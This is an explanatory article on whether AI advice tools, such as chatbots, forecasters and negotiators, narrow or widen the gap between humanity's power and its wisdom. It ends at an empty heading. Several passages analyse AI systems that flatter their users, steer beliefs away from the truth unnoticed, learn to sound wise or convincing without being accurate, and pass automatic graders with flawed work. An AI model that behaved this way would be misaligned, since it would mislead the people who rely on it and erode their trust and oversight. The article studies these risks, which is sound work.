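# How AI advice tools could widen the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom

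## What the power–wisdom gap is and where AI advice tools come in

The power–wisdom gap is the distance between what humanity can do with its technology and how well it judges what to do. The idea comes from people who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another disaster that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. AI advice tools are AI systems that people consult on what to believe or do, from general chatbots to specialised forecasting systems. Some people who study existential risk hope these tools will help humanity's judgment catch up with its power. Others fear the tools will widen the gap, for instance by flattering their users or by serving mainly those who want more power.

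### Power and wisdom

In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) traces humanity's growing power through the agricultural, scientific and industrial revolutions to the first atomic bomb, which may have given people the ability to destroy their whole future for the first time. Ord argues that wisdom has "grown only falteringly, if at all" over the same period. By wisdom he means the maturity, coordination and foresight that humanity would need to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. Ord credits the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". In a talk, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord (2020) compares humanity to an adolescent, because a typical species lasts about a million years and humanity, at 200,000, is just old enough to get itself into trouble. On that scale, a government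 that plans one election ahead is planning only a few hours ahead.

Ord's main illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. A Soviet submarine, B-59, had been hiding underwater for days, out of radio contact, when an American warship began dropping warning charges around it. The captain thought that war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Meanwhile, American leaders assumed that the Soviets would answer a conventional attack on Cuba with conventional weapons. They did not know that the Soviets had already put more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons on the island to destroy an invasion fleet.

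The gap is a risk factor rather than a catastrophe in itself. *Existential risk factor*, an EA Forum wiki entry that cites Ord's book, defines a risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor lowers that probability. War between great powers is another risk factor. Humanity could well survive such a war, but it would make several worse things more likely.

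The gap raises existential risk because power determines how much damage a bad decision can do, and wisdom greatly affects how often people make bad decisions. Societies mostly learn by trial and error, which fails when they can't recover from the first error. Ord puts the chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century at about one in a hundred, and the existential risk this century at about one in six. He expects the risk to keep rising if power keeps outgrowing wisdom. Even a constant risk of one in six per century would give humanity slightly less than even odds of lasting four centuries. Ord offers these numbers as best guesses, open to revision, but the argument depends only on the risk growing with power and not shrinking by itself.

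The claim that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom is less certain about wisdom than about power. *The Precipice* describes considerable moral progress, including wider recognition of the rights of women, children, the poor and minorities, less acceptance of violence and, over the last sixty years, concern for the environment and animals. A reader could fairly take this as evidence that wisdom has grown. Power and wisdom also have no common unit, so "gap" is a figure of speech. Despite both objections, we can still ask the narrower question of whether people judge well enough for the decisions their technology now requires. Ord does not conclude that technology should stop. He points out that without it, an asteroid or some other natural disaster would eventually wipe out humanity.

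### What wisdom means

In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, a contest run in 2024 with the research group AI Impacts, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. He says a plan can be smart but unwise if each step follows cleverly from the last but the planner has lost sight of the purpose and ends up working against it. His account of wisdom also includes noticing that an old way of framing a problem contained bad assumptions.

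In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology and computer science to give a fuller account. They argue that people need wisdom for intractable problems, which analysis alone cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale; nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities; the situation lies far outside anyone's experience; or finding the best answer would take an impossible amount of computation.

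People handle such problems with strategies on two levels. Lower-level strategies propose an answer, and include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal aids such as risk scores. These strategies often disagree, so people also need ways of choosing among them, which Johnson and colleagues call perspectival metacognition. It includes intellectual humility, seeking out other perspectives and adapting to context. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his expertise applies to this unusual case, then defers to him.

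Together, the two accounts support a working definition of wisdom as good judgment on novel, ambiguous or value-laden questions, including knowing the limits of one's knowledge and weighing other perspectives. The definition includes value-laden questions because most of the psychological models that Johnson and colleagues review treat concern for others and for the common good as central to wisdom, alongside skill in reasoning. A dictator who uses excellent forecasts to plan a purge is not wise, because his judgment about ends is terrible even though his judgment about means is good.

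There is no agreed measure of wisdom. Psychologists have tasks in which people reflect on a social dilemma and raters score the reflections, and Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI systems new, more detailed versions of them. Current tests of machine metacognition are narrower and mostly measure whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. A proper test would need to include the rich context of a real situation and grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Johnson and colleagues think even such a test could not replace watching the system in actual use. Cotton-Barratt's competition also listed metrics for wise thinking among its open questions. Claims that a tool has widened or narrowed the gap therefore rely on proxies, such as forecasting accuracy or the rate of some known mistake, each of which leaves out much of what wisdom means.

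### What the tools are

General chatbots are the most familiar kind of AI advice tool. When someone asks ChatGPT whether to accept a job offer, it gives advice, even though its developers did not build it only for that purpose.

Many of the specialised tools are still early versions or proposals. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) catalogues them. It comes from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI. A companion piece on strategic awareness, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), describes a forecasting tool. The user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns this into several precise questions, looks up comparable past cases, searches for further information and produces probabilities. It then explains the result in plain language and warns the user that the precise questions may differ from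 what they had in mind, and how. Forethought rates current AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones. However, their calibration is inconsistent, and past cases offer the least help with some of the most important questions.

Scenario-planning tools would explore what might happen if someone took a particular action. A user could ask what would happen if California tried to secede, and the system would simulate the main actors' decisions hundreds of times, then report the common outcomes and turning points. Tools for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, would help people understand the present. For example, a reader could click on a politician's statement and get an account of the likely incentives behind it.

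Other proposed tools would help more directly with individual decisions. A briefing tool would gather the relevant facts before a meeting, as an executive assistant does. A reflection tool would act as a Socratic coach in tricky situations. A more intrusive version, the "guardian angel", would run in the background and warn people when they are about to do something they might regret. Reliability trackers would show a speaker's past record on a topic next to their latest claim. For questions of value, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes systems that help people with moral reflection or work directly on hard philosophical problems. These catalogues also include automated negotiators, which go beyond advice because they would look for bargains on their users' behalf.

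### Three ways to widen the gap

Arkhipov's good sense mattered because of where he was. An equally sensible clerk in Moscow would have changed nothing that day. The average of everyone's judgment is therefore the wrong quantity to track when assessing risk. Forethought's essay *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* makes the related point that some groups' grasp of what is true could affect outcomes more than others'.

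Power-weighted judgment puts this into a formula. Give each actor a share of power *p*, with all the shares adding up to one, and a quality of judgment *q* between zero and one. Multiply the two for each actor and add up the results:

*J* = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ

Suppose a government holds 60 per cent of the power and scores 0.5 on judgement, while everyone else holds 40 per cent and scores 0.8. Then *J* is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.62.

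An advice tool can lower the judgment of those who decide. If bad advice lowers the government's judgment from 0.5 to 0.4, *J* falls to 0.56. A tool can also shift power to actors with worse judgment. If the government's share of power rises to 80 per cent and nobody's judgment changes, *J* also falls to 0.56. *J* can fall even when the tool improves everyone's judgment. If everyone's judgment rises by 0.05 but the tool helps the government reach 85 per cent of the power, *J* drops to 0.595, and researchers who measured only whether users make better decisions would report a success.

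A tool can also raise power faster than judgment, which *J* doesn't measure. The shares of power always add up to one, so if everyone's power doubles, *J* stays at 0.62 even though each mistake can do far more damage. The size of the gap therefore depends on total power as well as on *J*. Cotton-Barratt worries about this kind of imbalance, where people can automate smart actions to a greater degree than wise ones. A chatbot that sped up weapons research a great deal and arms control a little would be an example, even if all its answers were correct.

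The figures above are invented, and nobody can measure *p* or *q* precisely. *J* is also an average, so it hides extremes. A small group with dreadful judgment and one per cent of the power barely changes *J*, but with the right pathogen it might do irreparable harm. The formula also counts each actor separately, so it doesn't show whether they all go wrong at once.

A forerunner of the formula, *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020), proposed assessing actions by their effect on each of those three qualities separately. *Key characteristics for evaluating future global governance*, which builds on that framework, lists as one implication that making an actor more intelligent may be bad if the actor is not benevolent enough. Power-weighted judgment instead includes benevolence in *q*. This is simpler, but it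 makes it easy to miss that better advice about means can give a ruthless actor more power without improving the actor's ends.

### Five ways the tools could fail

Most of the worry about AI advice tools concerns five failures, which do not all widen the gap in the same way.

| Failure | What happens | How it widens the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery of the powerful (sycophancy) | The tool agrees with, validates or flatters its user beyond what the facts warrant | Lowers the judgment of those who decide |
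| Service to power-seekers (exclusive access) | A few people use AI systems much stronger than anyone else's | Moves power to actors with worse judgment, provided the few do judge worse than the people they overtake; may also raise power faster than judgment |
| Correlated errors | Many deciders make the same mistake because they share a source or method | Lowers the judgment of deciders as a group, even if each one alone does no worse than before |
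| Manipulation of trusting users | The tool steers beliefs away from the truth, by accident or by somebody's design | Lowers users' judgment; where somebody designed it, also moves power to that person |
| Dependence (deskilling) | People lose an ability through handing the task to a machine | Lowers judgment, most visibly when the tool is wrong or unavailable |

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* ranks two dangers highest, both of which can be grouped with manipulation. Epistemic misalignment means that a tool steers its users' beliefs toward something other than the truth without anyone noticing. Trust lock-in means that users keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve it because they rely on that tool to judge the alternatives. Forethought is also somewhat worried that whoever has the best tools will use an information advantage to gain money or political power, and that people who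 rely on AI will gradually lose their ability to reason critically.

None of the five works mainly by raising power faster than judgment. Power can grow faster than judgment even when the tools work properly, if people find them more useful for gaining new capabilities than for deciding what to do with them.

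## The case that AI advice tools narrow the gap

Hardly anyone wants humanity to go extinct, or AI systems to seize power from it. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), infers that most of the risk comes from "unforced errors", which powerful people would avoid if they understood the danger. He thinks the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people held well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This reasoning underlies the hopeful view of AI advice tools, that better advice could prevent many catastrophes without changing what powerful people want.

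Finnveden offers the estimate as a personal judgment, and it depends on people's motives. A leader who knowingly accepts a one-in-ten chance of disaster for a large prize has not made a mistake that a forecast could correct. Another leader may understand the danger and still race because rivals will. Supporters of the tools propose building some that help rivals reach agreements, but they have less to offer when a leader knowingly accepts the risk for the prize.

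### Getting the protection before the danger

The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They argue that to get through a dangerous period, people have to see the problems coming, work out what would help, agree on a plan, and carry it out. They want AI tools for each step.

Forecasting tools would warn people about new technologies and their strategic consequences in time to prepare. A forecaster with a strong enough record could also lead rivals to expect the same outcome. For instance, two governments that each expect to win an arms race might both hold back if they trusted a forecast that neither would win. Fact-checking systems, including ones that grade other AI systems for truthfulness, would help people avoid misplaced trust in a fast-moving crisis. Tools for moral reflection would guard against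 ethical mistakes that are catastrophic but too subtle for most people to notice.

Coordination tools could prevent the catastrophic decision to race when everyone can see the danger but nobody will stop first. An automated negotiator could examine far more possible agreements than diplomats have time for, and could take each side's secrets into account without revealing them. AI systems could also serve as arms inspectors. A government might accept an AI inspector if it trusted the system not to leak whatever else it saw, and might then sign a treaty it would otherwise have refused.

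The remaining tools go beyond advice. They include automated research on AI safety, better information security and systems that screen for dangerous pathogens.

Companies will build many of these tools anyway, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could speed up an important one by decades. They think extra effort might bring the most profitable tools forward by a few weeks or months, and those that companies neglect by many months or even years. But when AI is advancing quickly, its capabilities can change a lot in a few months, so even a small speed-up could make a protective tool available before the danger it guards against.

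If the protection against a dangerous capability would arrive after the danger, speeding it up reverses the order only when the speed-up is longer than the delay. To take invented figures, if the protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it, a three-month speed-up has a one-in-eight chance of reversing the order. If the range is ten years either way, the chance is one in eighty. The argument is therefore strongest where the same AI progress makes both the danger and the protection possible at about the same time. When the speed-up is shorter than the delay, it still reduces the time people are exposed.

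Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting datasets of past decision-making errors, creating benchmarks for tasks such as negotiation, and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power for protective tools. One team can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require many parties to agree. They suggest that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now. They also warn that small cliques could use coordination tools to gain and keep power, and that tools that make commitments binding could help people extort others or lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them. Speeding up useful applications might also speed up AI in general, which is one reason people disagree about building these tools early.

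Finnveden explains why the protection may come late if nobody intervenes. He distinguishes using AI to understand the world, through forecasting, policy analysis and philosophy, from using it to build new technology. Builders usually get better feedback, can rely more on precise mathematical models and have less political bias to correct for. A company can easily tell whether it has developed a powerful technology, but it is much harder to tell whether it has correctly forecast that releasing the technology would cause an irreversible disaster. Developers can therefore train AI more easily to build technology than to understand the world.

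Finnveden gives another reason to introduce the tools early. People may support a truth-seeking method while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, and oppose it once they learn that it contradicts those beliefs. A government that adopts an AI forecaster before a controversy arises might find the forecaster's conclusions harder to dismiss later.

### Advisers that would warn against an intelligence explosion

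Once AI systems can design better AI systems, AI progress could accelerate rapidly, in what people call an intelligence explosion. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that trustworthy AI advisers would tell people to avoid this explosion if it was dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around their advice.

He describes two ways this might happen. In one, everybody has an adviser that puts their long-term interests ahead of flattering them. Most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and their advisers point this out. People also know that everyone else has similarly good advice and will probably reach the same conclusion, so a large majority openly opposes the race and stops it. In the other, governments consult the advisers. Each government might otherwise sabotage its rivals' AI projects for fear of falling behind. Good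 advice would show all of them what they stood to lose and which institutions and hardware could verify an agreement.

Goldhaber does not want anyone to build advisers that argue for a particular policy. If developers wrote the conclusion in advance, he says, people would have no reason to trust it. His argument needs several assumptions, some of which he sets out as premises and others as reasons for doubt:

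- People turn to AI advisers and trust them.
- The advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth and avoid deceiving themselves.
- Different advisers share enough of these methods that they and their users can trust one another's reasoning.
- The advisers can foresee the danger but are not yet superhuman, and they are at least roughly aligned with human interests.
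- AI companies have not trained their systems to play down concerns about AI development.
- People can check the advice, and can tell truthful advisers from those that companies merely market as truthful.
- Trustworthy advisers arrive in time, even though they may take longer to build than systems that are simply smarter.

In a later essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber worries that some groups will listen to cautious advisers while others race ahead, which he says would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each hunter does best by cooperating as long as the others do too, so good information about what the others will do may be enough for them to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. The argument therefore also depends on the payoffs. If a company's leaders believed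 they would control the resulting AI and gain enormously from it, an honest adviser might agree that racing served their interests. It would then have to persuade them to care about everyone else, or help others stop them.

Chris Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, a prize-winning entry in Cotton-Barratt's essay competition, proposes aiming for a different kind of explosion, one in wisdom. Wisdom might build on itself because wiser people are better at recognising good advice and noticing which of their assumptions need questioning. Leong imagines this happening across a group of cooperating organisations rather than inside a single AI system, with people and AI advisers improving each other's judgment. A wisdom explosion might not require the most powerful models, since many of the wisest people are not exceptionally clever.

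Leong also thinks that responsible people would benefit more from wisdom technology than reckless people. Reckless people are less likely to want it, would find it harder to develop and might not know what to ask it. If they did get it, it might make them realise they were being foolish. Such a realisation is more plausible with an adviser that questions its user's goals than with one that only supplies forecasts. Leong accepts that more capable systems could help reckless users work out what to ask, though they might still ignore the answers.

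### AI forecasters against human experts

Forecasting provides the best evidence that AI can match good human judgment, because events eventually show who was right. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead. The best AI model in their sample scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others.

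The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters gave *p* = 0.41, which is little evidence that it was. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, where an AI system benefits less from being able to process large amounts of data.

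The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and none of the 527 it had tested by August 2026 had demonstrably beaten that price, nor had the superforecasters. A forecaster could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the market.

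Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running live contests. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one from early 2026, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of AI systems answered the same 99 questions, such as what petrol would cost in the United States in April. Metaculus formed the AI team from the ten systems that performed best on other questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from them. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Zero means a tie, and −20 means the AI team's probability for the actual outcome was about 18 per cent lower than the professionals'.

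| Contest | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap between the professionals and the AI systems in the latest contest was far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). The best people still have some advantage as individuals, since four of the professionals outscored every AI system. In a separate Metaculus tournament, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026. The forecaster de Neufville had written that AI could not compete with the best people, but a year later he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with an AI forecasting company.

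AI systems forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best humans, and they make this skill much easier to get. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

However, a good forecast narrows the gap only if it improves somebody's decisions, and people may ignore or misunderstand it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites the most direct evidence on this, an experiment with 991 people. Giving people an assistant built on the long-outdated GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

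### Finding agreement and correcting false beliefs

AI can also help groups agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a British political issue, such as immigration or the minimum wage. The mediator drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Across experiments involving 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased.

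People had a modest preference for the AI's statement, choosing it 56 per cent of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The AI's statements presented the majority's position better, but did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. More importantly, groups were less divided after using the mediator, whereas groups whose members simply shared their opinions were not. The researchers found the same pattern in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population.

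This is encouraging evidence that AI could help rivals reach agreements, although strangers discussing childcare have much less at stake than governments negotiating over weapons. It is weaker evidence that AI improves judgment, because Tessler and colleagues trained the mediator to maximise the group's approval, and a group can approve a statement that is wrong. Researchers have also done relatively little to test how well AI supports deliberation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes.

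Experiments on conspiracy theories do measure movement towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A control group that chatted with the AI about something else showed no comparable change. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the AI's claims and rated more than 99 per cent of them true and none false.

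*Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the AI's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. The effect disappeared when the AI could not use facts and evidence. A tool that persuades people through evidence has an advantage when it argues for true claims. Finnveden calls this asymmetric persuasion and wants developers to increase it, so that AI becomes better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. But the researchers chose which beliefs to target and which way to push them, so the experiments show only that AI can correct a false belief that somebody has already identified as false.

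### How far the results reach

Decision-makers usually need more than the kind of forecast that tournaments test. They also want to know what will happen if they choose one option rather than another. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

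Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the economy will probably do badly if a certain party wins the next election. The party might be likely to win because the economy is already doing badly, in which case voters can't learn from the forecast what effect voting for it would have. An AI system could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting every combination of the relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. The institute is testing the idea in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

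Forecasters have also done badly on AI, the subject on which Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Goldhaber most want good advice. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts doubt that this record shows any special weakness. But if it does, AI advisers may give too little warning of the dangers that the hopeful view relies on them to foresee.

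Questions about values are harder still, such as whether a country should accept a small risk of catastrophe to end poverty ten years sooner. Forecasts can inform the choice, but no later event will show that the country weighed the risk against the benefit correctly. Leong notes in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* that people can usually recognise wisdom only across many situations over a long time. If developers train an adviser on people's ratings of its wisdom, it may learn to sound wise or to repeat its raters' views.

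Leong would instead train each AI adviser to imitate a particular person whom its developers consider wise. It is easier to check whether a philosopher would have given certain advice than whether the advice is wise, especially if the philosopher is alive to ask. Users could also consult several advisers and see where they disagree, which might discourage users from trusting any one adviser too much. But someone still has to decide whom to imitate, and the advisers may not be much wiser than the people they imitate.

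Some of the value of good advice may come from the work of producing it. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader experienced in scenario planning argued that its main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people together to think about the future. A tool that delivered four finished scenarios might leave out options that someone in the group would have raised.

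A reader of *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* suggested to Goldhaber that a problem remains, because giving AI good judgment in philosophy and long-term strategy might require AI that learns as efficiently as humans. Current systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill, so they do best in fields where data and feedback are plentiful, such as mathematics and coding, and lag in philosophy and strategy. Building AI that learns as efficiently as humans could greatly increase AI's capabilities in general before anyone has wise advisers to help manage the result.

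## The case that they widen it by default

People who expect AI to widen the gap between power and wisdom argue that if companies follow their usual incentives, AI will improve faster at the work that creates power than at the work that good judgment requires. Even if nobody builds bad advice tools on purpose and the tools get better every year, they could still fall further behind the decisions people need them for.

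### What a computer can check

Developers improve AI systems partly by having them attempt a problem many times. An automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the system more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. This works well for code and mathematics, because a computer can run tests on code and check a proof line by line. Nobody can write a checker for whether a country should sign a treaty. Developers can pay people to rate the advice instead, but ratings cost more than automatic checks and take longer to collect.

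AI can get far when its work can be checked automatically, as in mathematics. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five human contestants fully solved. AlphaProof had practised on millions of problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. No comparable procedure could certify that a plan for governing AI is wise.

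Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well, because a mathematician could hardly prove a famous theorem without understanding it. AI can now supply a proof that nobody understands. Understanding may still follow, and a shorter version of the Riemann proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared within five days.

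The argument from checkability is that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, and that such tasks make up more of the work that creates power than of the work that good judgment requires. In an invented example, designing a weapon and working out a sensible policy for it each take 100 days. The design work includes 80 days of checkable tasks, such as coding and simulation, while the policy work includes only 30. If AI makes the checkable tasks ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the design takes 28 days and the policy 73, so the policy arrives 45 days after the weapon. If AI also halves the time that all the other tasks take, the design takes 18 days and the policy 38, which still leaves a gap of 20 days. The policy falls behind in both cases even though AI speeds it up, so evidence that AI helps policymakers would not refute the argument.

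The first claim has good support. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most tasks AI companies have only writing about the task, with no record of anyone doing it. A model trained on strategy guides to the board game *Dominion* learns to write convincing advice without learning to win. A minister's AI adviser could have the same weakness if it learned politics from memoirs and commentary.

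But Reed's reasoning makes the second claim less certain, because much of the work that creates power is also hard to check. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. Outside coding, he expects progress to depend on slow, expensive use in the real world. Even so, an army that tries a new drone soon finds out whether it works, while a government that accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe will probably see nothing go wrong and learn very little about whether it should have taken the risk.

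The forecasting results fit the argument from checkability. We can check an ordinary forecast against what happens, but after a choice we see only the outcome of the option taken. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if a given condition held.

### Why philosophy may lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, expects philosophy to be especially hard for AI. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares it with drawing hands, which AI image generators used to give four or six fingers. Hands were hard partly because the training data contained few good pictures of them. But anyone can spot a sixth finger, developers can photograph more hands, and hand anatomy is well understood. Good philosophy is also scarce in the training data, but nobody can quickly produce more of it, explain exactly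 what makes it good or easily tell whether an AI system is improving at it. Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, as one would expect from the comparison.

People need philosophical judgment outside academia too, to decide what to value and how much risk to accept for it. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* describes Dai's broader view that AI abilities are skewed even more than human ones towards short tasks with easily checked results. Its title suggests that a model saved partway through training might do philosophy better than the finished model. If so, some of the training that makes AI better at other work would be making it worse at philosophy. There has been little analysis of whether current training helps or hurts AI's ability to do philosophy.

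A critic commenting on Dai's essay asked why AI would not learn philosophy from the existing literature and human feedback. The critic also thought people would notice if an AI system reasoned badly and would refuse to hand it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that things could go wrong even without such a handover. Technology could keep advancing faster than philosophy, leaving people without the wisdom to handle it. Religious or ideological groups might use new technology to lock in their current values as a display of loyalty. AI systems that had learned to persuade might also give people bad philosophical arguments that they did not know how to resist. Dai was unsure about much of this, but thought the uncertainty left plenty of room for risk.

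AI companies may not be well placed to solve the problem. Dai says their alignment teams, which try to make AI systems behave as intended, have almost no oversight from professional philosophers. He compares this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the opposing case in *Can AI do philosophy?* The blogger accepts that nobody can directly verify most philosophical answers, but gives about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Humans seem to have learned some philosophy even though evolution did not select them for true beliefs about the nature of time, so a general ability to reason may extend to questions whose answers nobody can check. Philosophy also requires few physical experiments, so AI might do it quickly.

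Bentham's Bulldog favours a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to whichever did best. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could fail if good answers in ethics depend on starting with the right intuitions, because careful reasoning from bad ones might only make a system's errors more consistent.

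The 60 per cent also refers to what is possible in principle, and Bentham's Bulldog does not say when it might happen. A reader could accept the whole case and still expect wise AI to arrive after the technologies people need it for. Not everyone wants wise AI to arrive sooner, and one proposal is to deliberately keep AI "smart but not wise".

### Training towards the wrong target

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This can cause epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers its users away from the truth without anyone noticing. A developer wants an adviser that gives true answers, but on a hard question can only measure something related to truth, such as whether experts find the answer convincing. At first, training the adviser to convince experts also makes it more accurate, because experts reject obvious mistakes. After that, the adviser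 can raise its score by being right more often or by sounding right more often, and a developer who measures only expert approval can't tell which is happening.

A simple model shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that an answer's score is its accuracy plus its polish, and that the two vary independently along bell curves with variances *a* and *b*. If someone picks answers because they score well above average, the expected share of that advantage that comes from accuracy is

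*a* / (*a* + *b*)

When accuracy and polish vary equally, the share is a half. When the standard deviation of polish is three times that of accuracy, *b* is nine times *a* and the share falls to a tenth. Picking high scores still improves accuracy in this model, but anyone who treats the score as a measure of accuracy will think the improvement is ten times larger than it is. If gains in polish reduce accuracy, the answers can get worse while the scores rise.

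This happens even in programming. According to Reed, software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers can at least recognise a bad solution, but for many philosophical questions nobody can recognise a bad answer.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which credits Dai with raising the concern, gives the example of digital minds (minds that run on computers). People might hand the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or might mistreat digital minds that are. An AI adviser that had learned to satisfy human raters might favour whichever view they found more comfortable. Asking the digital minds would not settle whether they are conscious, since an AI system can learn from its training data to talk about suffering whether or not it suffers. Trust lock-in,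 where users rely on a tool to judge its own alternatives, would make either mistake harder to correct.

The example shows how much could go wrong, but not how likely that is. Epistemic misalignment is hard to measure because, by definition, nobody has noticed it. Researchers could look for it indirectly by training advisers on questions with known answers, hiding those answers from the raters, and checking whether the advice the raters approve of is also accurate.

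### Gradual disempowerment

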